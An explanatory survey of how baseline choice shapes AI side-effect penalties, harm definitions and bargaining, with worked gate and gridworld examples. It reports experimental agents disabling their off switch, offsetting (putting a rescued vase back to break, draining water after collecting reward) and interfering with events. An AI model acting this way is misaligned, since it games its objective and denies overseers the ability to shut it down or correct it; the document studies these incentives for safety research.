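# Choosing the counterfactual baseline in impact measures, harm definitions and bargaining guarantees

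## What a baseline is, and how changing it changes the verdict

A baseline is the outcome, state or policy with which someone compares an actual or planned outcome. Several everyday terms depend on one. A side effect is a change that an agent makes beyond its task, so identifying one requires some idea of how the world would look without the change. A person who is harmed ends up worse off than in some other course of events. A party's gain from an agreement is what it gets beyond what it would have had without one. These terms don't specify the baseline, so a designer, a court or the parties have to choose it. Two people who choose different baselines can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether someone was harmed.

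Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, uses baselines in three separate lines of work. The work on side effects goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), in which Armstrong and Levinstein asked how a powerful AI could pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, and otherwise leave the world much as it was. They noted that "low" impact needs a baseline for comparison, and chose the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. Later researchers built penalties that lower an agent's score as the world departs from such a baseline.

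Definitions of harm come from moral philosophy. Carlson (2018) sets out the standard wording of the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a statistical measure that an algorithm can use.

The bargaining use is the oldest of the three in mathematical form. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect from a chance to cooperate, and he took no cooperation as the reference. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, called this reference the "status quo", and the usual name today is the disagreement point. Engineers who apply the idea to artificial agents have to specify this point themselves, and Garrido-Merchán (2026),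 in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, remarks that they usually leave it implicit.

### A river gate and two farms

Suppose an AI controls a gate that divides river water between farm A and farm B. This example is small enough to work by hand, and we can use it to introduce the terms that researchers assume readers know. Most of these terms come from reinforcement learning, which trains programs with numerical feedback.

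The state describes everything relevant at one moment, such as how far the gate is open, how high the river is and how wet the fields are. An action is something the AI can do at that moment, such as raising the gate by ten centimetres. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, for instance "open fully whenever the river passes two metres". After each action the AI receives a reward, a number its designers use to score how well it is doing. The no-op is the action of doing nothing, which for the gate means sending no command. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the no-op has the same effect as switching the AI off for that step.

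Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. In the version Nash used, the numbers come from choices between gambles. If farmer A is indifferent between 7 tonnes for certain and an even chance of 5 or 10 tonnes, then the utility of 7 tonnes is exactly halfway between the utilities of 5 and 10. These choices don't determine a unique scale. If u describes the farmer's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a utility of 12 means nothing until someone chooses where zero lies. Nash put it at the outcome without cooperation. To keep the arithmetic simple, the gate example treats tonnes of crop as if they were utility.

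The AI's plan for the season yields 7 tonnes for A and 4 for B, written (7, 4). We can compare this with three obvious alternatives. Last year the farms harvested (5, 6). If the AI left the gate untouched all season, they would harvest (8, 2). If the gate opened and closed on its customary schedule, they would harvest (5, 5).

| Baseline | Yields under the baseline (A, B) | Farm A under the plan | Farm B under the plan |
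|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's yields | (5, 6) | gains 2 | loses 2 |
| Gate untouched | (8, 2) | loses 1 | gains 2 |
| Customary schedule | (5, 5) | gains 2 | loses 1 |

The harvest is (7, 4) in every row. Farm B loses 2 tonnes compared with last year and 1 tonne compared with custom. Compared with leaving the gate untouched, B benefits from the AI's action and A is harmed. The verdicts differ only because the baseline changes, since the water, the crops and the farmers' wishes are the same in each case.

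When a decision rule treats losses differently from gains, as rules about harm and side effects generally do, the choice of baseline can change which plan the AI picks and therefore where the water goes. The baseline makes no difference to an AI that maximises total yield, because subtracting the same baseline from every option leaves their ranking unchanged. But suppose a second plan yields (6, 5), the same total of 11 tonnes, and the AI must pick the plan that imposes the smaller loss. Against the untouched gate, A loses 1 tonne under the first plan and 2 under the second, so the AI picks (7, 4). Against last year's yields, B loses 2 tonnes under the first plan and 1 under the second, so the AI picks (6, 5). It also picks (6, 5) against the customary schedule, because neither farm loses anything under that plan.

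Philosophers have found the same pattern in cases that don't involve machines. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses an example from Alastair Norcross, who imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a poor son and deserves none. The will harms him compared with inheriting the whole estate, but benefits him compared with inheriting nothing. Norcross concludes that there are no basic facts that a given act harms a given person, only facts about which alternatives would have been better or worse for them, and that the context of the conversation determines which alternative people have in mind.

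Eggleston objects that, if Norcross were right, a speaker could truthfully say both that yesterday's claim "the act was a harming" was correct and that the act was not a harming. A defender of Norcross can reply that the speaker has merely failed to mention a change of context. That reply works well enough for the farms, where a speaker can remove the puzzle by saying "harmed relative to custom". It is less help to a court, or to a designer writing an objective for an AI, because each needs one verdict to act on and so has to defend one baseline over the others.

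### Predicting an effect and saying what would have happened

Two of the three baselines in the table describe harvests that will never happen, and there are different levels of knowledge about such harvests. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of modern causal analysis, sorted causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists as seeing, doing and imagining.

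Seeing uses records to estimate P(y | x), the probability of a harvest y in years when people found the gate in position x. If the gate stayed untouched mainly in flood years, when no one could reach it, the records for an untouched gate are mostly records of floods. Doing removes that confusion by using P(y | do(x)), the probability of harvest y if someone sets the gate to x regardless of the weather. A planner needs this quantity to predict the effect of an action. Imagining uses P(Y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability of a given harvest under gate setting x, for a past season in which the setting was in fact x′ and the harvest was y′.

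The measured benefit of a plan can depend on whether the baseline is predicted beforehand or worked out in hindsight. Suppose B harvests 4 tonnes under the AI's plan whatever the weather. If the gate is left untouched, B harvests 1 tonne in a dry season and 3 in a wet one, and both seasons are equally likely. In spring, the AI predicts an average harvest of 2 tonnes with the gate untouched, so it expects the plan to add an average of 2. By autumn, everyone knows which season occurred. If it was dry, the plan added 3 tonnes, and if it was wet, the plan added 1. The spring forecast was sound in both cases, but it estimated the average gain across possible seasons, whereas the autumn figure is the gain in the season that occurred.

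Judging in hindsight also requires stronger evidence. Farmers can run trials to learn the average effect of a gate setting, but they cannot repeat the same season with a different setting. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives a medical example in which a patient took a drug and recovered, and someone asks whether that patient would have recovered without it. Answering this requires a full causal model, with assumptions about how the drug and the body work.

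Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call it counterfactual reasoning to compare a past event with its absence, and causal reasoning to compare a future event with its absence. An AI choosing its next action can often use causal reasoning alone. A baseline such as "the world in which the AI was never switched on" requires counterfactual reasoning, since the AI is already running. For simplicity, Armstrong and Levinstein instead compared the probable state of the world given that the AI is on with its probable state given that it is off, and mentioned in a footnote that a counterfactual comparison might be better. To make sure that "off" had some probability, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Because the gas acts randomly, a signal blocked by it, unlike one blocked by a flood, would be evidence of hardly anything else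 about the world.

### "Default" as description and as standard

Researchers in all three areas often call the baseline a default, and the word has two senses. In the descriptive sense, the default is what happens if no one intervenes, or what usually happens. In the normative sense, it is what ought to happen, or what the people involved have a right to expect.

Philosophers met this ambiguity while trying to distinguish threats from offers. A threat makes its target worse off than some baseline, and an offer does not. Robert Nozick described that baseline in 1969 as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reviews his example of a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since refusing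 leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat if the baseline is how it is morally permissible to treat a person.

When the two senses give different baselines, Nozick proposed using whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case, but then an employer who proposes to fire an idle worker is making a coercive threat, because the worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. Alan Wertheimer, in an influential account, always uses the moral standard. He asks whether a proposal would leave people worse off than they ought to be, which often depends on their rights. Judgements about coercion then presuppose a theory of rights, so people who disagree about rights will disagree about who is threatening whom.

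The same distinction applies to the river gate. An untouched gate is a descriptive default, but the customary schedule could describe how people normally run the gate or state what each farm is entitled to. Suppose A has ignored the schedule for years and taken extra water, so that (8, 2) is now the ordinary harvest. The AI's plan gives B 4 tonnes, which is 2 more than B has come to expect and 1 less than it is due. Calling the plan a benefit to B means using the harvest that resulted from A's overuse as the baseline.

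For milder examples from medicine, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug's effects with those of a placebo, which represents the absence of treatment, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice, which is a norm the doctor was supposed to meet. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who dies because an automated system missed an operable tumour. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human radiologist had found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that the fair comparison is with the outcomes possible under that policy, the best available. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, and consider it an advantage of their definition that it can express such disputes. This is reasonable, since the definition identifies exactly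 what the family and the hospital disagree about, but they still have to settle the disagreement on other grounds.

### Two questions to ask of any baseline

A baseline is manipulable if someone with a stake in the verdict can move it. Suppose A learns that a judge will compare the AI's plan with an untouched gate. Before the season starts, A winds the gate further open on its own side, so that leaving it alone would now yield (10, 0). The AI then brings about the same (7, 4) as before, but A's measured loss has grown from 1 tonne to 3. Last year's harvest is harder to change, although a farm may misreport it, and a farm that expects this year's figure to become next year's baseline has a reason to inflate this year's figure. The customary schedule is only as secure as the process for amending it. In the simple case he treated, Nash ruled the problem out by assuming that neither bargainer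 could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

A baseline is well defined if it gives one definite answer. Last year's yields do, which is much of their appeal, but a comparison with the past attributes to the plan everything else that has changed since. In Norcross's example, a doctor eases a dying patient's growing pain, but the patient still feels worse after the treatment than before it. Most philosophers think such cases refute the before-and-after test, although Unruh (2022) defends it against them in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*.

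"If the AI had done nothing" is less definite than it sounds. Norcross distinguishes three readings of such a phrase: the agent is present but inactive, the agent is absent, or the world is as similar as possible to the actual one except that the agent does not perform this particular act. For the gate, these readings can each give a different outcome. If the AI is present but idle, the gate stays where it is and the farms get (8, 2). If no one had ever installed the AI, a human keeper might still be working the gate by the customary schedule, and the farms would get (5, 5). In the world most similar to the actual one, the AI may run a nearly identical plan, and the harvest would barely change.

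Adam Wingårdh takes the doubt much further in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that the victim would not have been. The gate example avoids this problem only because its numbers are stipulated. On a real river, farmers who saw the gate idle might have dug a ditch, hired a pump or called the water authority, and B's harvest would have been different in each case.

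## Three baselines for penalising side effects

Researchers who design penalties for side effects mostly set aside the question of what the farmers would have done if the gate had stayed idle. They work in formal models that include a no-op action and a known rule for what follows it. Every baseline therefore has a definite value in these models, and researchers can use simulations to test how an agent behaves under each one.

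Krakovna and colleagues, a group at DeepMind, split a side-effect penalty into a baseline state and a formula that measures how far the actual state is from it. At each step their agent receives

r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − β · d(s<sub>t+1</sub>; s′<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>. The action leads to the state s<sub>t+1</sub>, and s′<sub>t+1</sub> is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation measure d gives the distance between these two states, and β is a constant, set by the designer, that converts this distance into reward.

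The formula has no list of forbidden effects. It penalises intended effects and side effects alike, so the robot causes an effect only when the reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose breaking something gives d = 0.5, and a robot can save 1 point by walking through a vase and earn 50 points by making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With β = 10, the penalty for a breakage is 5 points, so the robot walks around the vase and still makes the omelette. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.5 points and it breaks the vase. With β = 200, the penalty is 100 points and it makes no omelette. A fixed rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much people wanted it.

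### The starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Let s<sub>t</sub><sup>(k)</sup> be the state at time t if the agent follows its own policy until time k and takes only no-ops after that. The three common baselines are then:

- The starting-state baseline, s′<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>0</sub>: the state of the world when the agent was switched on.
- The inaction baseline, s′<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>t</sub><sup>(0)</sup>: the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
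- The stepwise inaction baseline, s′<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>t</sub><sup>(t−1)</sup>: the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of the inaction baseline in which nobody ever turns the AI on. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent is present and always takes the no-op.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well, and the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will do so. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

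We can use a pond on farm B to derive the incentives from the definitions. The pond holds 10 units of water when the AI starts and loses 2 units a day to drought. The AI can add or drain water through the gate. We write d for the difference between the actual and baseline water levels. The table gives the total of d over three days for four plans.

| Plan | Level on days 1, 2, 3 | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
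|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8, 6, 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 2 units every day | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Add 6 units on day 1 only | 14, 12, 10 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Add 6 units on day 1, drain 6 on day 2 | 14, 6, 4 | 14 | 6 | 12 |

Suppose first that the AI has no task involving the pond. Under the starting-state baseline, it gets a penalty of 12 for doing nothing, because the penalty includes the effect of the drought. It can reduce the penalty to 0 by moving water into the pond every day, though nobody asked it to. This is interference, where the AI stops a change it did not cause so that the world stays close to the baseline. Under the other two baselines, the drought also lowers the baseline level, so the AI gets no penalty for doing nothing.

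Now suppose the farmer asks for 6 units on day 1, and the AI earns its reward on delivery. Under the inaction baseline, the pond would be at 8, 6 and 4 units over the three days, so the delivered water counts as a deviation of 6 each day. If the AI drains that water on day 2, after collecting the reward, its total penalty is 6 instead of 18. This is called offsetting, and it leaves the farmer without the requested water. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset because the delivery becomes part of the baseline the next day. The AI is penalised 6 once, and draining the water would be a new deviation that adds another 6.

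### Measuring the distance from the baseline

The experiments used two main deviation measures, relative reachability and attainable utility. Both compare what the agent could still do from the actual state with what it could do from the baseline state.

Relative reachability counts the states the agent can no longer get to. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) as the highest expected value of γ<sup>N</sup> that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, the distance makes no difference as long as the agent can get there. The measure then averages the losses over all states y in the set S:

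d<sub>RR</sub>(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>y</sub> max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The worked example is a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose the baseline is the room with both vases intact. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken. It has lost two of the four states, so d is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, d is 3/4. But if the baseline is a room in which only the second vase is broken, an agent that has broken only the first vase has lost just one state, and d is 1/4. Changing the baseline therefore halves the penalty for breaking only the first vase.

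An older measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking more adds no penalty.

Attainable utility measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of goals, rather than in which states it could reach. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and V<sub>i</sub>(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued function i. The measure averages |V<sub>i</sub>(s′) − V<sub>i</sub>(s)| over the set. It counts both gains and losses in ability, whereas relative reachability usually counts only losses. Either measure can be defined either way, and the choice matters for the off switch.

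### What happened on the conveyor belts

In experiments published in 2018 and revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state. They explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then followed what they had learned for 1,000 more. For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The agents did not observe this score. The researchers used a perfect simulation to get the outcomes of the no-op, which a real agent would have to estimate.

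The sushi environment tests for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it. The starting-state baseline penalises the agent for this loss, which the agent can avoid by knocking the sushi off the belt.

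Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8, since it had no reason to interfere and usually didn't. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both reduced the score to 0. With the inaction or stepwise inaction baseline, every penalty gave a score close to 1. Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum and can't influence the agent.

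In the vase environment, a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. An episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent has plenty of time left after removing the vase. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, because the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. All penalties with the starting-state or stepwise baseline performed well here.

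Some penalties did not lead to offsetting even with the inaction baseline. When undiscounted relative reachability counted only losses, it did not penalise taking the vase off, because the agent could always put it back, so there was nothing to offset. When the same measure counted gains as well, the agent did put the vase back, since an intact vase makes states reachable that are unreachable in the baseline. So the baseline makes offsetting possible, but whether an agent does it also depends on the deviation measure.

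In both environments, the good and the bad behaviour gave the agent the same task reward, so even a tiny penalty could decide which one it chose. This is why no choice of β improved the combinations that scored 0. It is also why we can learn from the scores which way a baseline pushes an agent, but very little about how strongly.

Across all the environments, the stepwise baseline did best when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, and the inaction baseline did equally well with undiscounted relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding these failures a bare minimum. Their tests did not include an agent that builds a helper to act while the agent itself idles, or a car on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash.

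### Attainable utility preservation and the off switch

Turner and colleagues built the stepwise comparison directly into the penalty. Their method, attainable utility preservation, scores each action against the no-op in the same state:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, no-op)|

Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s. The agent maximises R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where R is the task reward and λ weights the penalty, as β does. SCALE(s) is the sum of the Q<sub>i</sub>(s, no-op), and dividing by it makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary functions.

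The penalty is meant to protect people's ability to correct a mistaken objective. If the agent stays able to pursue many different goals, it probably stays able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues represented these goals with randomly drawn auxiliary functions, usually 30 of them, and found that even five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, although a gridworld with one crate allows few independent goals.

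The division by SCALE also shows how a penalty can stop an agent from finishing its task. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary function. Every Q<sub>i</sub> falls to zero, so the penalty equals SCALE. Dividing it by SCALE and multiplying by λ leaves a net reward of 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing, but with λ above 1 it never finishes.

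Turner and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. In their off-switch test, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables the switch within two steps. The agent should leave the switch alone and fail the task. Another environment has a vase on a belt, as before. In a third, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should not block the pallet. The relative reachability agent in the table uses the inaction baseline.

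| Method | Leaves the off switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets the pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, losses only | No | No | Yes |

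The results for the vase and the pallet agree with those of Krakovna and colleagues. The off-switch results depend on whether the penalty counts gains. Take an auxiliary function that gives 1 point for every step the agent remains switched on. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, staying on for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points, and shutdown is worth about 0. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises this value by about 250. The agent therefore incurs a large penalty for disabling the switch if all changes count, but none for this gain if only losses count.

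This works only if the comparison extends far enough into the future. After a single no-op, the agent still has one step left to disable the switch, so its best attainable value is still 249 and the penalty shrinks to 1. Turner and colleagues therefore compare inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues also ran the off-switch test, but only with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility if they penalised only decreases, and left it alone if they penalised every difference. However, penalising every difference also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

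The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' test, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, which they suggest is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. The difference may come from the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best behaviour in each environment, while Turner and colleagues kept λ at 0.67 and report that their agent also left the switch alone once λ was above 1. If so, an agent with the starting-state baseline leaves the switch alone only when the penalty is large enough to outweigh the reward for the task.

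### Why not compare with the present?

A simpler option would be to compare the result of each action with the state just before it. A reader suggested this in the comments on Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post by Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind work's lead author. If a car is about to roll into a pedestrian and kill them, the death would count as a large change under this comparison, even though it is the outcome of doing nothing.

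Turner replied that he liked this baseline but that it gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. In the off-switch example, the agent is running and able to avoid shutdown, so its present value under the "stay on" function is 250. If it lets people switch it off, this value drops to 0 and it incurs a penalty of 250. If it disables the switch, the value stays at 250 and there is no penalty. With an inaction rollout as the baseline, where doing nothing ends in shutdown, the agent instead incurs the penalty of 250 for disabling the switch and none for allowing shutdown.

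The reader had also wondered whether the baseline should represent what ought to happen. Vika answered that it is meant to describe what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalised for effects it did not cause. Specifying what ought to happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. With a descriptive baseline, if someone dies while the agent does nothing, the measure does not count the death as part of the agent's impact.

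### Future tasks and a baseline policy

So far, "interference" has been an informal label for what the agent does with the sushi. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally and derives a penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment.

In the future-task method, the agent earns a bonus for being in a state from which it could complete possible future tasks. Each task i is to reach some goal state, and its value from state s is V<sub>i</sub>(s) = E[γ<sup>N<sub>i</sub>(s)</sup>], where N<sub>i</sub>(s) is the number of steps the agent needs. The bonus is proportional to the average of V<sub>i</sub>(s) over all tasks. An agent that breaks a vase loses the bonus for every task that involves the vase.

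On its own, this bonus brings back the sushi problem, because a future task might require the sushi. For example, take a model with two states, in which the sushi is either on the belt or eaten, and eating it can't be undone. Suppose a future task is equally likely to require either state, and γ is 0.99. We can compare the total bonus an agent collects from the next step onwards. If it does nothing, the person eats the sushi and the agent collects 0.495β. If it keeps the sushi on the belt, it can still reach either state and collects 0.985β.

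Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as always taking the no-op. They imagine a reference agent that has followed this policy since the start and is now in state s′. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the bonus depends on the slower of the two:

V<sub>i</sub>(s, s′) = E[γ<sup>max(N<sub>i</sub>(s), N<sub>i</sub>(s′))</sup>]

If the reference agent can never complete a task, that task is worth nothing to the real agent either. In the sushi model, the person eats the sushi in the reference agent's case, so tasks that need the sushi no longer count. An agent that does nothing still receives 0.495β. An agent that keeps the sushi now receives 0.490β, because it is one step further from the remaining goal, so the agent does better to let the person eat.

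Formally, an interference incentive exists if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the current task's reward is removed and only the bonus remains. Without a task reward, any departure from the default must have a purpose other than the task. In a deterministic environment, the corrected bonus never creates this incentive. The bonus depends on the slower of the two agents, which takes at least as long as the reference agent, so no policy can collect more than the baseline policy.

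The experimental results were consistent with the proof. In a version of the sushi environment where interfering required a longer route, the agent without a baseline policy interfered in every episode, and the agent with one never did. When a neural network approximated the values, the interference rates were 0.64 per episode without a baseline policy and 0.05 with one. The baseline policy did not weaken the protection against other side effects. In the hardest environment, where the agent could push three boxes into irreversible positions, the network agents averaged 1.04 side effects with or without a baseline policy, compared with 3 for an agent that had no bonus.

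The proof does not cover environments with chance events, so Krakovna and colleagues propose a refined definition for them. For example, an agent stands idle in a room where there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person comes, and should not break the vase itself if no one does. A baseline that averaged the two cases, with the vase 10% broken, would not represent either requirement clearly. The baseline policy should therefore be optimal for the bonus in each possible run of events, with the random seed held fixed.

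Nobody can rerun events with the same seed outside simulated environments, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to apply the refined definition there. The definition requires a judgement in hindsight, like the autumn assessment of the river gate.

The future-task method runs its baseline policy from the start of the episode, so it returns to an inaction baseline. This brings back the incentive to offset, which the group accepts because the stepwise version misses some delayed effects.

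### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly compares one action at a time with a default. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) explicitly chose the stepwise inaction baseline in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, because it penalises the agent only once for each effect and gives inaction no penalty. Their agent moves through a grid with breakable vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. The penalty counts only losses in attainable utility, but the grid has no off switch, so the experiment doesn't test the weakness that Turner and colleagues found in such penalties.

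When the vats were empty, the penalty raised the share of unbroken vats from 0.038 to 0.995. When a person was trapped inside one, it reduced the rescue rate from 0.987 to 0.003. Without the penalty, the agent had freed the person only because the vat was in its way. With it, the agent was penalised for breaking the vat but not for leaving the person inside, because the person would also stay there under the no-op. The stepwise baseline worked as intended in both cases, but a good outcome for the person required an additional objective. Tong and colleagues kept the baseline and added a term that rewards the agent for improving the person's situation compared with the no-op, which raised the rescue rate to 0.998.

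Work on oversight and harm also compares actions with a designated baseline. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) measure a similar penalty from a designated baseline action in each state, which may be a no-op or another cautious choice such as deferring to a human. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a rate of harm from each outcome, and measures the harm against a reference action that the designer specifies or a baseline policy supplies. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers actions by AI agents such as payments, emails and database changes, and lets a contract identify the no-op. An action has a side effect if it changes the probable next state of designated external systems compared with that no-op, and the agent can't quickly and cheaply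 reverse the change by itself.

The penalty in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is closer to the comparison with the present that Turner warned about. It extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. Its no-op is imaginary and leaves the world exactly as it is, so the penalty compares the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. To handle shutdown, Nayebi gives deference to humans and access to the off switch their own terms in the agent's objective, with weights large enough that the impact penalty can't override them. This answers Turner's objection, but in a world that changes by itself, a frozen baseline would still penalise the agent for changes it did not cause.

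*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses an inaction baseline, but to evaluate an agent as a whole, and it compares values instead of states. The baseline is the expected value, by the designer's own preferences, of the future in which no one deploys the agent and people carry on as before. An agent that achieves less than this is detrimental. The paper measures how detrimental by adding a second reference point, the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences, and calculating how far the agent's performance has fallen from the first towards the second.

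In Marklund and colleagues' worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the second reference point is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost about half the baseline value. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state the world is already in, and about 3.7 from the improvements that people would go on to make without the agent. An agent that achieves 5 would therefore look like a success compared with a world frozen in its starting state, although people would have been considerably better off if nobody had deployed it.

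## Delayed effects and when an agent should undo its actions

The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the early gridworld tests. However, it compares the world just after an action with the world just after a no-op, and many consequences take longer to appear.

Suppose an agent at the top of a tower drops a vase. One step later, the vase is in the air and still whole. It would also be whole if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives no penalty yet. At the next step, the agent does nothing. The baseline for that step starts from the current state, with the vase already in the air, so the vase falls and breaks in the baseline too. The agent therefore never receives a penalty for the broken vase.

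Relative reachability and attainable utility look ahead to some extent, because they measure what the agent could still do. If nobody can catch the falling vase, the agent loses the option of having a whole vase as soon as it lets go, and it incurs the penalty then. But these measures can miss an effect that the agent could prevent and doesn't. An agent that puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt can take it off again, so it has lost few options or none. If it then leaves the vase there, the measures miss the breakage, because by then the vase would break by default if the agent did nothing.

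### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues extend the comparison into the future. They take the actual state after the action and the baseline state after a no-op, and from each they predict what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. These two predictions are the inaction rollouts. A discounted sum turns each one into a single number, the rollout value:

RV<sub>x</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) = (1 − γ) Σ<sub>k≥0</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> V<sub>x</sub>(s<sub>t+k</sub><sup>(t)</sup>)

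Here s<sub>t+k</sub><sup>(t)</sup> is the state after k no-ops. V<sub>x</sub> is how well the agent could do at goal x from that state, where the goal might be reaching a particular state or earning an auxiliary reward. The discount factor γ gives later states less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollout values, averaged over all goals.

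Suppose a vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. Let V be 1 while the agent could still have a whole vase and 0 afterwards, with γ = 0.9. If the agent had kept hold of the vase, V would be 1 at every step, and the rollout value would be 1. With the vase on the belt, V is 1 for two steps and then 0, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent receives the difference, 0.81, as a penalty when it puts the vase down.

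A vase that breaks after k steps gives a difference of γ<sup>k</sup>. With γ = 0.9, a break 50 steps away adds only about 0.005 to the penalty, but with γ = 0.99 it adds about 0.6. The discount factor therefore determines how delayed an effect can be and still add much to the penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's original version compares the two rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens later.

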